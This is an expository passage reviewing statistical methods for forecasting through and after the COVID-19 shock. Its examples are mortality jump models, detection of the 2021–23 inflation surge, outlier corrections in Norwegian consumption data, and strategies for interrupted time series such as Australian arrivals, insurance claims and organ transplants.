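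$N_t$ equals 1 in a year with a new shock and 0 otherwise, $Y_t$ is the size of the shock, and $\beta_x^{(J)}$ is the shock's age pattern. If $a$ is zero, the jump lasts one year, as in Liu and Li's model. In a second version, a jump keeps a fraction $b$ of its original effect in the following year and has no effect after that.

Goes and colleagues estimate the model from yearly changes in log death rates. The table shows the changes that a jump of size 1 causes, using their US estimates of 0.39 for $a$ and 0.50 for $b$.

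| Type of jump | Shock year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| One year | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Fading, $a=0.39$ | +1 | −0.61 | −0.24 |
| Two years, $b=0.50$ | +1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The four differ only after the shock year, so these estimates needed data from later years. To separate new shocks from the lingering effects of old ones, Goes and colleagues had to assume that at least one year after the first shock had no new shock. They chose 2023, the last year of their data.

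They also needed a strong prior that shocks are rare, about one year in 21 on average. With a weaker prior, the model tended to label many smaller bumps as shocks. With the strong prior, the two-year version gave 2020 and 2021 a probability near one of being US shock years and every other year a probability near zero.

Goes and colleagues compared the versions on data for the United States, Spain and Poland, using a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. The two-year jump did best in all three countries. The fading jump scored 6.5 points better than the one-year jump in Spain and only 1.0 better in the United States, but 3.7 worse in Poland. These scores measure how well the models fit the data used to estimate them. To test forecasts, the researchers had to use data from the world wars in England and Wales, where their models also did better than Liu and Li's. This is evidence that shocks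 can persist, though the effects of a war may fade quite differently from those of a virus.

The next table applies the treatments to the example in which the index should have been −40 but was −37. It ignores differences between ages and assumes the actuary correctly identifies the shock as 3 points.

| Treatment | Projection for next year | Projection 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the year | −37.9 | −55.5 |
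| Zero weight in the drift only | −38.0 | −57.0 |
| Separate pandemic term, permanent | −38.0 | −57.0 |
| Separate pandemic term, halving every year | −39.5 | −60.0 |
| Fading jump, $a=0.39$ | −39.8 | −60.0 |
| Drop the year completely | −41.0 | −60.0 |

A pension fund looking twenty years ahead needs to know whether the shock will fade at all far more than how fast, but the speed matters more to a life insurer setting next year's premiums.

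### What deaths since 2022 show

In *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, Liu and Zhou (2026) examined US deaths from 1968 to 2023 by age and cause. Life expectancy at age 35 fell by roughly 2 to 2.5 years in the worst part of the pandemic. It recovered slightly in 2022 and 2023 but remained well below its 2019 level.

The overall figure combines causes of death whose rates changed very differently. From 2019 to 2020, death rates from the group of causes that includes COVID-19 rose by about 40 to 70 percent among people aged 25 and over. Deaths from external causes, such as accidents and drug overdoses, rose by 10 to 25 percent among people aged 10 to 64. Cancer death rates mostly changed by less than 5 percent, and deaths from other infectious diseases fell among children.

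To describe what happened next, Liu and Zhou give each cause its own initial jump at each age. They multiply it, $\tau$ years after 2020, by

$$\pi_c(\tau)=\gamma_c\,\beta_c^{\alpha_c}\,\tau^{\alpha_c-1}e^{-\beta_c\tau}$$

Here $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ are parameters for cause $c$, unrelated to the Lee-Carter age terms. The curve can rise before it falls, unlike a jump that fades at a fixed rate. The size of the effect depends on $\gamma_c$, the timing of the peak mainly on $\alpha_c$ and the speed of decay on $\beta_c$.

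For US men, the estimates imply that by 2023 the effect had fallen to about 13 percent of its 2021 size in the cause-of-death group that includes COVID-19, but only to 66 percent for external causes. An actuary who applied one rate of decay to all deaths would probably expect too quick a recovery among young adults, for whom external causes matter most. This matters to insurers that sell both life insurance and annuities, since deaths at working ages mainly affect life insurance and deaths in retirement mainly affect annuities.

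The curves are less informative about later years. Three parameters describe each cause's path after 2020, but the sample contains only three years after 2020, so a close fit is weak evidence that the shape is right. Liu and Zhou acknowledge that the longer-term decay depends on the formula they assumed.

Forecasters also don't know which earlier trend US mortality would return to. Remaining life expectancy for men aged 35 rose from about 40 years in 1995 to 43.5 in 2010, then hardly changed until 2019. An actuary who measures the trend from 1995 to 2019 would expect a gain of about 0.15 years per calendar year, while one who starts in 2010 would expect almost none. Over 20 years, the two forecasts would diverge by about three years of life expectancy, which is more than the largest drop during the pandemic.

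## The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023: outlier, level shift or new trend

Actuaries could publish several scenarios for mortality after the pandemic, but a central bank has to set one interest rate. In 2021 inflation rose sharply in the United States, the euro area and Britain. The Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) judged the rise temporary and waited until 2022 to raise interest rates. By October of that year, euro area inflation had passed 10 percent.

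They had some reason to expect the rise to be temporary. The Kent Clark Center's *The Great Inflation Debate* explains that lockdowns had disrupted the supply of goods just as consumers switched their spending from services to goods, and both changes seemed likely to unwind by themselves. The Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, called the rise "transitory" in speeches in July and August 2021, according to *Forecasting in turbulent times* by Giannellis, Hall and colleagues. VoxEU's *Rising inflation is worrisome. But not for the reasons you think* records that on 19 November the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, still expected the causes of the rise to fade over the medium term. By late December, the major central banks had signalled that they were more worried that inflation would persist, The Japan Times (2021) reported.

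The data briefly supported the view that the surge was transitory. US consumer prices rose at an annualized rate of 10.1 percent in June 2021, 5.5 percent in July and 3.4 percent in August. The excess over a 2 percent norm fell from 8.1 points to 3.5 and then 1.4, a decline of nearly 60 percent a month, as in a textbook transitory change. But by October the rate had risen to 11.5 percent.

Nearly all other forecasters missed the surge too. US inflation averaged 6.9 percent over 2021. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) collects forecasts that institutions and surveys published during the year. Each source's average forecast was too low, ranging from 2.7 percent (the Congressional Budget Office) to 4.5 percent (the Cleveland Fed, which updates its estimate daily). The International Monetary Fund also repeatedly underpredicted inflation, according to *How We Missed the Recent Inflation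 Surge* (Koch and Noureldin, 2023).

Economists can only estimate with models how much the delay raised inflation. In a small model of US output and prices, Stevanović finds that removing all demand shocks from the last three quarters of 2021 lowers peak inflation by about 2.5 percentage points. No forecast would have let policymakers offset every demand shock at once, but Stevanović also cites a 2024 estimate by Giannone and Primiceri that the Federal Reserve's loose policy added roughly 3 points to the peak.

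### One shock, three series

The shape of an inflation shock depends on which series the forecaster looks at, because inflation is the change in the (log) price level.

| What happens to prices | Price level | Monthly inflation | Annual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| They jump once | Level shift | Additive outlier | High for twelve months, then normal |
| They catch up gradually to a higher level | Gradual level shift | Transitory change | Rises, then falls |
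| They rise faster for good | Trend break | Level shift | Climbs for twelve months and stays high |

The question was whether prices had moved to a higher level or begun to follow a steeper trend. Calling the inflation "transitory" therefore never meant that prices would come back down.

Annual inflation, the figure that central banks target and newspapers report, is slow to show whether a surge is an outlier, a level shift or a new trend. If quarterly inflation, expressed at an annual rate, rises permanently from 2 to 6 percent, the annual figure rises to 3, 4, 5 and then 6 percent over four quarters. Giannellis and colleagues therefore suggest forecasting from quarterly changes. They fitted an autoregression with three lags to euro area and UK inflation, once with quarterly rates and once with annual ones, and the quarterly version followed the 2021 upturn much more closely. Both versions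 used coefficients estimated on data up to 2023, so the comparison between them is fair. The quarterly model also beat the central banks' forecasts, but that is less impressive because its coefficients already reflected the surge.

### Testing from the date of a known shock

Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detection of Structural Breaks*, argue that the existing literature on breaks could not have helped the central banks. The usual tests treat the date of a possible break as unknown, but in 2020 everyone knew that an enormous shock had just hit. Hall and colleagues propose testing for a break from the date of the shock and repeating the test as each new observation arrives. Their Monte Carlo simulations suggest that this method would have identified a break in inflation by the end of 2020, well before policymakers recognized one.

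The test gains power because the forecaster doesn't have to search for the break date. Suppose inflation shifts by one standard deviation of its monthly noise in March 2020, after a long stable history, and the forecaster tests in December with ten shifted observations. The table assumes that the forecaster knows the noise level.

| Procedure | 5% critical value | Chance of detecting the shift in December |
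|---|---|---|
| One test, date known | 3.84 | 89% |
| A test every month for ten months, date known | about 6.5 | 73% |
| Search over the middle 70% of dates | 8.68 | 59% at best |

The last figure is generous, because trimming would exclude March 2020 from the search altogether. The middle row allows for repeated testing. A forecaster who tested every month against 3.84 would have about a 19 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten months, and raising the critical value to 6.5 brings that back to 5 percent. Much of the advantage survives the correction. (I.e. knowing the date is worth more than the repeated looks cost.)

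A harder problem is that the shock and the break may have different dates. Suppose inflation shifted in April 2021 but the forecaster was testing for a shift from March 2020. By September 2021, only six of the nineteen observations since March 2020 would have shifted. The signal strength would then be 6²/19, or about 1.9, compared with 6 for a test from the correct date. Even in retrospect, researchers have not agreed on a date. Stevanović lets the parameters of one model change from January 2020, De Santis and Tornese, in *Macroeconomic regime change and the size of supply chain disruption*, test for a break in March 2020, and Castle and colleagues find the first break in UK prices in April 2021.

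Choosing the pandemic as the shock to test also relies on hindsight. It was one of several large shocks this century, and a central bank using the method would presumably have tested after each of them. With five independent rounds of monitoring, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 percent. Even a real break may be too small to matter for the forecast, as Boot and Pick found for most of the breaks in their US series.

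Researchers also disagree directly about what the data could have shown in December 2020. Stevanović argues that the latest observations still belonged to the low-inflation regime, so no test could have found a change that had not yet appeared in the data. Inflation had been weak during 2020, and Stevanović notes that this pulled models with changing parameters in the wrong direction. If a test had rejected stability then because average inflation had moved, the change it detected might well have been a fall. De Santis and Tornese, writing after the surge, could not reject the hypothesis of no break in March 2020.

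These objections make the historical claim doubtful, but they don't refute the simulations, which measure how well the method finds the kind of break the researchers put into the artificial data. It seems more plausible that testing from a known date would have helped in the second half of 2021, when there were high inflation figures to test and the central banks were still calling them temporary.

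### From two large errors to a new trend

The procedure that Castle and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't need a date in advance. It starts from a model with a deterministic trend and waits for the forecasts to fail:

1. Forecast the next month. If the error is significantly large, add an impulse dummy for that month and forecast again with the old trend.
2. If the next error is also large and has the same sign, add a second dummy.
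3. Replace the dummies with a step, a linear broken trend or a log-linear one (which rises quickly and then flattens). Keep the version that leaves the dummies insignificant.
4. Forecast from the new trend until another large error appears, then start again.

The dummy in step 1 is an intercept correction for a single date, so a lasting change shows clearly in the next error. However, in Castle and colleagues' simulations, the forecast made with the dummy is slightly worse after a trend break than the forecast with no correction.

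The table shows why growing errors point to a trend break. It gives the errors a forecaster would make by projecting the old trend, with noise left out and the first error scaled to 1.

| What happened to the series | First error | Second | Third | A year after the first (monthly data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-linear broken trend | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.8 |
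| Linear broken trend | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The pattern depends on measuring every error from the old trend line. If a model instead starts each forecast from the latest value, a level shift produces only one error, while a linear trend break produces an error of the same size each period.

Castle and colleagues tested the procedure on 10,000 artificial series with 80 observations before a break in the slope. If the slope changed by at least four standard deviations of the noise per period, one observation after the break was enough for the impulse dummy to be significant at the 1 percent level more than 90 percent of the time. A change of two standard deviations took two observations to detect that often. With no break, the dummies were significant about 1 percent of the time, as expected at that level.

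These rates measure how often a forecaster would notice that something is wrong, which is easier than identifying what it is. For the change of two standard deviations, the second error averages four standard deviations, so it is hard to miss. But to rule out a level shift, the forecaster has to show that the second error is larger than the first. The expected difference is two standard deviations, with noise of 1.4 standard deviations, so a 5 percent test would reject a level shift only 29 percent of the time.

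The simulations support adjusting the model quickly when the break is large. A linear broken trend gave the best forecasts when fitted to a single observation for breaks of two standard deviations or more, and to two observations for moderate breaks. The log-linear trend didn't match the shape of the simulated breaks, but it still forecast better than making no adjustment.

A wrong guess from one observation can cause a large forecast error. Suppose the monthly noise is 0.2 percent, about what Castle and colleagues find for UK prices, and an outlier of 0.52 percent is just significant at the 1 percent level. A forecaster who mistakes it for a linear trend break will overpredict prices a year later by about 6.8 percent. With the log-linear trend, the overprediction is about 2 percent, which is a good reason to prefer that trend when there is little evidence. Castle and colleagues normally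 wait for a second error because of this risk.

### British prices, 2021 to 2024

Castle and colleagues applied the method to the log of CPIH, the UK consumer price index that includes owner occupiers' housing costs. Their data begin in January 2010. They used indicator saturation to find ten earlier changes in trend, then advanced the forecast origin month by month from March 2021.

The first miss came immediately, in April 2021, when prices were 0.70 percent above the forecast, an error with a t-ratio of about 3.2. The May dummy had a t-ratio of 5.4. A log-linear trend starting in April, the first of four breaks, made the April and May dummies unnecessary. Its coefficient came from the April error alone and was 0.70/ln 2, or about 1.0 percent.

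| Large errors | Replacement | Months forecast | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2021 | Log-linear trend from April 2021 | May to September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October and November 2021 | Linear trend from August 2021 | November 2021 to March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April and May 2022 | Log-linear trend from March 2022 | May 2022 to September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | Downward log-linear trend from October 2023 | November 2023 to March 2024 | Not reported |

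The third and most striking set of forecasts used price data ending in April 2022. It tracked prices for seventeen months, through a peak in annual inflation above 9 percent and the first eight monthly falls after it. Castle and colleagues point out that most of the Bank of England's interest rate increases were still to come. A companion paper, *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2026), reports substantial gains over the Bank's own projections.

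How much of this could a forecaster have done at the time? Less than the table suggests, for several reasons.

The choice of the new trend relied partly on the May 2022 figure, even though the trend's coefficient was estimated only on data to April. A forecaster working at the time could not have made that choice until June, when the figure came out. The same applies to May 2021. In both cases, the first month in the forecast evaluation is also one of the two months used to identify the break.

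Choosing the shape is a bigger problem. After the April 2021 error of 0.70 percent, a linear trend implies a second error of 1.40 percent and a log-linear trend implies one of 1.11 percent, a gap of 0.29 points. But the forecaster has to predict the second error from a noisy first one. With monthly noise of 0.2 percent, the prediction and the outcome together are uncertain by about 0.45 points, so two observations aren't enough to distinguish the shapes reliably. A year later, the two trends are more than 6 percent apart. The researchers picked a log-linear trend, then a linear one, then another log-linear one. After looking at the graph, they also started the second trend two months before the first error that revealed it. Each choice is defensible, but they made all of them knowing there had been a surge.

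The third forecast also peaks largely because of the shape of its trend. A log-linear trend slows down by construction, and the one that starts in March 2022 adds about 0.5 percent to prices in May 2022 but only about 0.1 percent in May 2023. Annual inflation then falls as the steep increases of spring 2022 drop out of the twelve-month comparison. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly what happened. By summer 2023 the model was overpredicting prices slightly, and a Chow test over all seventeen months rejected it at the 1 percent level.

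The next break can also make forecasts from a new trend wrong. The first new trend forecast five months almost perfectly, but its coefficients imply annual inflation of only about 2.8 percent in April 2022, when the actual figure was 7.8 percent. A policymaker who had adopted the method in June 2021 would have reached much the same conclusion as one who believed inflation was "transitory". INET Oxford quotes Castle as saying that the forecasts are very accurate except immediately after each shift. That is fair, but the model contains ten changes of trend in the eleven years before the surge and four in the three years after. A forecast one year ahead, which is about how long interest rates take to have much effect on inflation, will therefore often span another change.

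The last episode provides the cleanest evidence. Castle and colleagues fitted the October 2023 trend to a single error, without waiting for a second. Their forecasts of annual inflation for April to August 2024 had an RMSFE of 0.43 percentage points and were a little low on the whole. The data for those months, at least, could not have influenced the choice of model because they arrived later, but inflation was also calm in that period.

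The comparison with the Bank of England also needs care. Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) finds that the Bank made large errors but still significantly outperformed standard time-series benchmarks and did about as well as professional forecasters. One of those benchmarks, a random walk, had an RMSFE of 2.3 points one quarter ahead between 2019 and 2023. The figures in the table are far smaller, but they exclude most of the seven large errors that triggered the corrections.

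So the method looks useful for avoiding repeated errors. The unadjusted trend would have kept underpredicting prices month after month, while the method limits the underprediction to one or two months per break. A forecaster could run it alongside other models, as its inventors recommend, without trusting its long-range forecasts.

More frequent data might shorten the wait. *Turning Points in Inflation* applies break tests to the slope of log price indexes built from detailed, high-frequency data, including prices in Argentina during the disinflation of 2024 and 2025. Daily prices give forecasters many more observations per month, though prices on neighbouring days contain much of the same information.

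### Borrowing the 1970s

Stevanović instead borrows data from the past, because none from the new regime existed in December 2020. Forecasters had used the same method with the 2008 crisis. A simple model fitted to US inflation from 1960 predicted about 3.5 percent for 2021. Adding the errors that the same kind of model made from February 1978 to January 1979 raised the forecast to 6.83 percent, and actual inflation was 6.93 percent.

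That is suspiciously good, and a forecaster could have chosen many other twelve-month windows. Stevanović acknowledges that the window is somewhat arbitrary and also builds a version that averages errors over 96 forecast origins between 1973 and 1980. The case for choosing the 1970s rests on signals that Stevanović describes as observable in December 2020, but the New York Fed didn't publish one of them, its index of supply chain pressure, until January 2022. Some of the other signals, such as recovering oil prices and loose monetary policy, were visible then.

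Stevanović reports using the 1970s analogy in May 2021 to make a forecast far above any other available at the time. This is better evidence than a forecast reconstructed afterwards, but it is one forecast, and we hear about it because it turned out well. In February 2021, Americans over 60, who remembered the 1970s, expected more inflation than people under 40 (4.0 against 3.0 percent). This finding also calls for caution, because the older group had expected more before 2020 as well, when inflation was low.

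### A changed economy or a run of large shocks

A run of positive shocks can keep inflation high for two years without a structural break. Suppose 70 percent of any gap between inflation and its mean carries over to the next month. Monthly shocks averaging 1.2 points will eventually hold inflation 4 points above its mean, with every parameter unchanged. While the shocks last, the data look the same as they would after a rise in the mean. The difference appears when the shocks stop and inflation returns to its old level.

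Most of the later evidence leans towards large shocks. De Santis and Tornese find that supply chain and energy shocks were unusually big at first and then gradually returned to their earlier size. Arce et al. (2024) find no apparent break in how energy prices feed into inflation, though they say the effect may have differed during the 2022 energy crisis. Stock and Watson (2025) conclude in *Recovering from COVID* that the anomalies in the real economy had largely disappeared by late 2022.

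*Inflation Persistence in Europe* (2022) shows that whether the surge looks permanent or temporary can depend on the sample. When observations were added one at a time, the estimated persistence of European inflation rose clearly after the shocks. The full-sample estimates implied that the effects were long-lasting but temporary. A forecaster following the estimates in real time could easily have mistaken the surge for a permanent change. Central banks had made the opposite mistake of expecting it to be brief.

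Under either reading, the price level does not return to its earlier path. The Irish Times' *What we must still learn about the great inflation disaster* (2024) reports that UK consumer prices rose 21.6 percent over the three years to March 2024. They would have risen 6.1 percent at the Bank of England's 2 percent target, so even with inflation back on target, prices would stay about 15 percent above that path.

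## How the adjustments performed once the recovery was known, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 many governments had lifted most of their pandemic restrictions, and forecasters could begin to check their adjustments against the recovery. Boug, Hungnes and Kurita (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Getting back on track*. They asked whether forecasters should correct extreme values at the end of a series as additive outliers, correct them as innovational outliers, or leave them uncorrected.

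### One shock, two corrections

The 2024 working paper of the same title gives the argument for systems of several variables, but one variable is enough to show it. Suppose 80 percent of a series' gap from its mean carries over to the next period, and ordinary errors have a variance of 1. On the last date, $T$, an additive shock $\theta$ of −10 hits the recorded value:

$$x_t=0.8\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad y_T=x_T+\theta$$

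Here $x_t$ is the undisturbed series, measured from its mean, and $y_t$ is the recorded series. The shock doesn't affect later values, so the next value is $0.8(y_T-\theta)+\varepsilon_{T+1}$.

A forecaster who makes no correction predicts $0.8y_T$. An innovational correction gives the same forecast if the coefficients are the same, because its impulse dummy is zero after date $T$ and the forecast still starts from the recorded value. Either way, the error is

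$$-0.8\,\theta+\varepsilon_{T+1}=8+\varepsilon_{T+1}$$

The forecast is 8 too low on average, and its mean squared error is 64 + 1 = 65.

The additive correction replaces the last value with the model's prediction from the date before, so the forecast becomes $0.8^2y_{T-1}$. Its error is $0.8\varepsilon_T+\varepsilon_{T+1}$, which averages zero and has a mean squared error of 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. The 0.64 comes from discarding the last observation, which contained an ordinary error as well as the shock. With a single outlier, the correction reduces the mean squared error if the shock is larger than one standard deviation of the noise.

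The additive correction's forecast error grows with the length of the disruption, because each discarded date adds another unknown error. With a carry-over of 0.8, the old errors fade and the mean squared error never exceeds 2.8. In a random walk they don't fade, so the mean squared error reaches 10 after nine disrupted quarters. The additive correction then beats no correction only if the last shock exceeds three standard deviations.

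All of this takes for granted that the shock was additive. If it persists, the additive correction is the biased one.

| What happened on the last date | No correction or innovational: average miss | Mean squared error | Additive: average miss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier of −10 | 8 too low | 65 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Innovational outlier of −10 | 0 | 1 | 8 too high | 65.64 |
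| Level shift of −10 | 2 too high | 5 | 10 too high | 101.64 |

The derivation shows how confident a forecaster needs to be before choosing a correction, but not which correction to choose. If the only alternative is an innovational outlier, the additive correction has the lower expected squared error once the chance of an additive outlier is just over 50 percent. If the alternative is a level shift, that chance has to exceed 60 percent.

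Boug and colleagues suggest choosing the correction based on the kind of event. They think additive corrections may suit pandemics, after which an economy can return quickly to its earlier path, and innovational corrections may suit financial crises, wars and natural disasters.

### Norwegian household consumption

They tested this on quarterly Norwegian data for consumption, income and wealth, starting in 1983. Their model is a VAR with six lags in which consumption moves back towards a long-run relation with the other two variables. Consumption fell by almost 20 percent in the first half of 2020, while income kept rising. They treated the nine quarters from the start of 2020 to the first quarter of 2022 as extreme. Their additive correction applies only to consumption, because the pandemic had much less effect on income and wealth.

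An additive term estimates how far consumption was from the path it would otherwise have followed, and an innovational term estimates how far it was from the level predicted from the preceding quarters. For the second quarter of 2020, both estimates are large, at about −18 and −16 percent. For the first quarter of 2022, when the Omicron variant brought new restrictions, the additive estimate is −7.5 percent but the innovational estimate is 0.1 percent, because consumption had already been so low that the model predicted another low quarter.

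The table gives the RMSFE for the logarithm of consumption up to the second quarter of 2024, so 0.055 is an error of about 5.5 percent.

| Last quarter in the sample | Additive | Innovational | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022 (disrupted) | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.057 |
| Second quarter of 2022 (normal) | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.083 |

The first row is the relevant one for a forecaster whose data end in a shock. There, the additive correction did better than no correction by only 0.002 in nine forecasts of one series, all made from the same forecast origin, which is very weak evidence in its favour. The innovational correction did worse than no correction.

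The additive model's lead is much wider in the second row, mostly because the other two models' errors rose. Its error fell only from 0.055 to 0.049.

### What one normal quarter adds

In a model with one lag, the forecast depends only on the last value. Once that value is normal, all three methods give the same forecast if their coefficients agree. With more lags, the disrupted quarters still enter the forecast. For example, if a series, again measured from the mean, equals 0.5 times its last value plus 0.3 times the one before, an additive shock of −10 one quarter before the forecast origin makes the uncorrected forecast 3 too low on average. The additive correction removes this bias.

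The normal quarter also improves the estimate of the shock. The forecaster can now estimate the undisturbed value using both the quarters before the shock and the quarter after it. In this example, this reduces the mean squared error of the additive forecast from 1.09 to 1.07. The gain should be larger after several disrupted quarters, because a prediction from the earlier quarters alone is then less precise.

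By this reasoning, a normal quarter after the shock should also help the uncorrected model. In the example, it reduces that model's average miss from 5 to 3. But in Norway, the uncorrected model's errors rose by almost half.

For the innovational model, part of the explanation is probably an old problem with impulse dummies in autoregressions. The second quarter of 2022 has no dummy, and the six quarters before it were all disrupted. That observation therefore combines a normal outcome with extreme regressors, which gives it a lot of influence over the coefficients. Adding it raised the innovational model's estimate of the share of the long-run gap that consumption closes each quarter from 0.24 to 0.28, while the additive model's estimate stayed at about 0.22.

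Slower growth may explain some of the rest. Norwegian consumption, income and wealth all grew more slowly after the pandemic than before it, so a model estimated mostly on older data would tend to predict too much growth. A forecast that started from the depressed first quarter of 2022 would also have had an error in the opposite direction, which could partly offset this one. A forecast that started from a normal quarter would not have had that offset.

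Boug and colleagues also ran simulations, with 10,000 artificial series for each case. Every series had 100 observations and nine additive outliers at the end, while the ordinary errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 percent. In some cases the growth equation's intercept also fell by one percentage point for nine quarters, starting before the last outlier and ending after it, and none of the models allowed for this. The table gives RMSFEs in percent for the main variable over eight quarters, using models with four lags. (The last three outliers are 8 percent in the first two rows and 6 percent in the others.)

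| Simulated case | Additive | Innovational | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers only, no normal quarter | 4.1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Outliers only, one normal quarter | 3.2 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Growth also falls, no normal quarter | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Growth also falls, one normal quarter | 3.6 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

As expected, the additive model does best in the first two rows, because the artificial data fit its assumptions exactly. The third row is more informative because the underlying series is also changing. The additive correction discards the evidence of that change along with the disruption, which makes the additive model the worst of the three. After one normal quarter it is the best again, although the uncorrected model is very close.

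The innovational model got worse with a normal quarter in both pairs of rows, as it did in the Norwegian data. The uncorrected model also got worse in the Norwegian data, but it improved in every simulated comparison.

A forecaster at the time would also have had trouble recognizing the normal quarter. Consumption was already back above its pre-pandemic level in the fourth quarter of 2021, and the additive estimate for that quarter is only −1 percent, so they could reasonably have declared the disruption over just before Omicron.

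### Six strategies for an interrupted series

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar (2024), in *Forecasting interrupted time series*, consider a wider range of adjustments. They assume that the forecaster knows a disruption has happened and wants sensible forecasts during and after it. They describe six strategies:

1. Use a highly adaptive model, such as exponential smoothing, that follows the series wherever it goes.
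2. Add intervention terms that describe the disruption.
3. Set the disrupted observations to missing.
4. Replace them with estimates of what would have happened otherwise.
5. Keep them but give them less weight.
6. Average the forecasts from several strategies.

The third and fourth strategies give similar point forecasts but different prediction intervals. A model that treats the values as missing accounts for the uncertainty about them. If they are replaced, the software treats the replacements as real observations, so the intervals are too narrow.

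Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar's first example is the monthly number of short-term visitors to Australia, which fell to 2,250 in April 2020 after the borders closed. The borders officially reopened in February 2022, though arrivals had begun to pick up in late 2021. At the end of each year from 2019 to 2022, they forecast the following twelve months. The forecasts from the end of 2019 all missed the pandemic. The table describes the later forecasts.

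| Strategy | Forecast for 2021 | Forecast for 2022 | Forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive models | Stayed near the recent low level, as arrivals mostly did | Nearly flat, missing the recovery | Caught the rise, exponential smoothing better than ARIMA |
| Intervention terms | Relatively good | Recovery far too steep | Much better, with suitably wide intervals |
| Set to missing | Pre-pandemic pattern | Pre-pandemic pattern | Much better, but intervals too narrow |
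| Estimated replacement values | Pre-pandemic pattern | Pre-pandemic pattern | Similar, with even narrower intervals |
| Average of the four | Poor | Poor | Reasonably good |

The intervention model described the closed border with a level shift and the reopening with a ramp, a regressor that rises by one each month. It failed in 2022 because it estimated the slope of the ramp from only three observations, October to December 2021, and the estimate was much too high.

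The model also used logarithms, so a straight line meant a constant percentage increase. Suppose arrivals had doubled every month and reached 40,000 in December. A ramp fitted to those three months would predict about 41 million visitors in October 2022, more than Australia's population. Almost any country reopening its border will see very fast percentage growth at first because it starts from almost nothing, and three early points aren't enough to tell when that growth will slow.

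Even this model benefits from some hindsight, because its level shift and ramp both end in October 2022, a date that a forecaster at the end of 2021 would have had to guess. The third and fourth strategies also treat October 2022 as the last disrupted month.

Averaging the strategies didn't fix the forecasts for 2021 and 2022 because the strategies forecast different outcomes. Adaptive models and intervention terms are meant to predict what will happen during the disruption, while the missing-value and replacement strategies predict what would have happened without it, so an average of the two predicts neither. Averaging across possible shapes of a shock avoids this problem because every forecast is for the same outcome.

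The second example is the daily number of pedestrians in Melbourne, averaged over 25 sensors. The city had six lockdowns, lasting from 5 to 111 days, and Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar made a new seven-day forecast every week through 2020 and 2021. An ordinary ARIMA model performed surprisingly well. Its forecasts were wrong for the first few weeks of the first lockdown, but only for a day or two at the start of each later one.

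A lockdown dummy did a little better than this, except around the first lockdown. Many people had started staying at home before the official date and were slow to go out again afterwards, so the legal dates didn't match their behaviour. For later lockdowns, the dummy's effect could be estimated from earlier ones, which isn't possible with a new kind of shock. Using the dummy also requires knowing, up to a week ahead, whether a lockdown will be in force.

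The replacement strategy went wrong in a different way here. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar estimated the missing lockdown values using data from before and after each lockdown, so the "forecasts" for those periods used later data and ran smoothly across the gap.

They didn't test downweighting on either series because no open-source software made it easy, though economists had applied the same idea to VARs in 2020 with their own code. They recommend intervention terms when the disruption has a simple shape, and an adaptive model when its shape is complex, its timing is unknown or the future is likely to differ from the past. When only forecasts for the period after the disruption matter, they recommend setting values to missing.

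Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar base that advice on graphs and their consulting experience. The paper shows forecasts but has no table of accuracy. They argue that it makes no sense to score a method during a disruption it is designed to ignore. That justifies leaving out the disrupted months, but not the months afterwards, when all the strategies are forecasting the same thing. For Australian arrivals, though, the data end in May 2023, so a comparison would have covered five months.

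### Supply chains, insurance claims and hospitals

For manufacturers and shops, Arora, Sachs and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting demand during and after supply chain disruptions*, add explicit terms for the disruption periods to an adaptive model, so that its estimate of ordinary demand doesn't absorb the whole shock. Ordinary exponential smoothing can't separate the disruption from ordinary demand. If it moves the forecast by 30 percent of each error, a one-month fall of 20 lowers the next forecast by 6, and about half of that reduction remains after two normal months.

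In tests on simulated and real data, the new model was more accurate overall than several traditional methods and performed better across the separate phases of a disruption. Scoring the phases separately is useful because a method that does well during a shortage can easily do badly once supplies return.

Health insurers used a simpler method and discarded all their data for 2020, according to Centre de Recerca Matemàtica's *Rescuing data from the pandemic*. This keeps one strange year from distorting premiums, but insurers still have to decide whether 2021 or 2022 was normal enough to use.

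In *Back to normal?*, Moriña, Fernández-Fontelo and Guillén (2026) propose a correction for claims data from a large private insurer in Spain. They forecast the usual level of health-care use from earlier data, test whether use during or after the shock year differed from that level, and turn the difference into a correction factor. They report that the median claims rate was 15 percent lower in 2020 than in 2019 and then rose.

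If the expected rate for 2020 had been the same as in 2019, the insurer could treat 2020 as 0.85 of a normal year. A customer with 1.7 claims would then have an adjusted annual rate of 2. Unlike deletion, this keeps the information about which customers claim more than others. It works best if the pandemic reduced everyone's claims by roughly the same percentage. If people postponed routine appointments but still went to hospital in emergencies, a single factor would raise emergency claims too much.

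*Scalable model selection for count time series with structural breaks* (Filosi, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer stretch of the recovery, using weekly organ transplants in the United States and Italy from January 2014 to October 2024. It compares more than 100,000 specifications. All of them allow the level to change from the first week of 2020, and half also allow the slope to change.

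For US transplants from deceased donors, the selected model has no pandemic change in level or slope, and its fitted trend continues at about 4.4 percent a year. For US transplants from living donors, the fitted level is 14.8 percent lower from 2020 on and grows about 3 percent a year, so it takes around five years to regain its old level. A forecaster in April 2020 would have seen both series collapse together.

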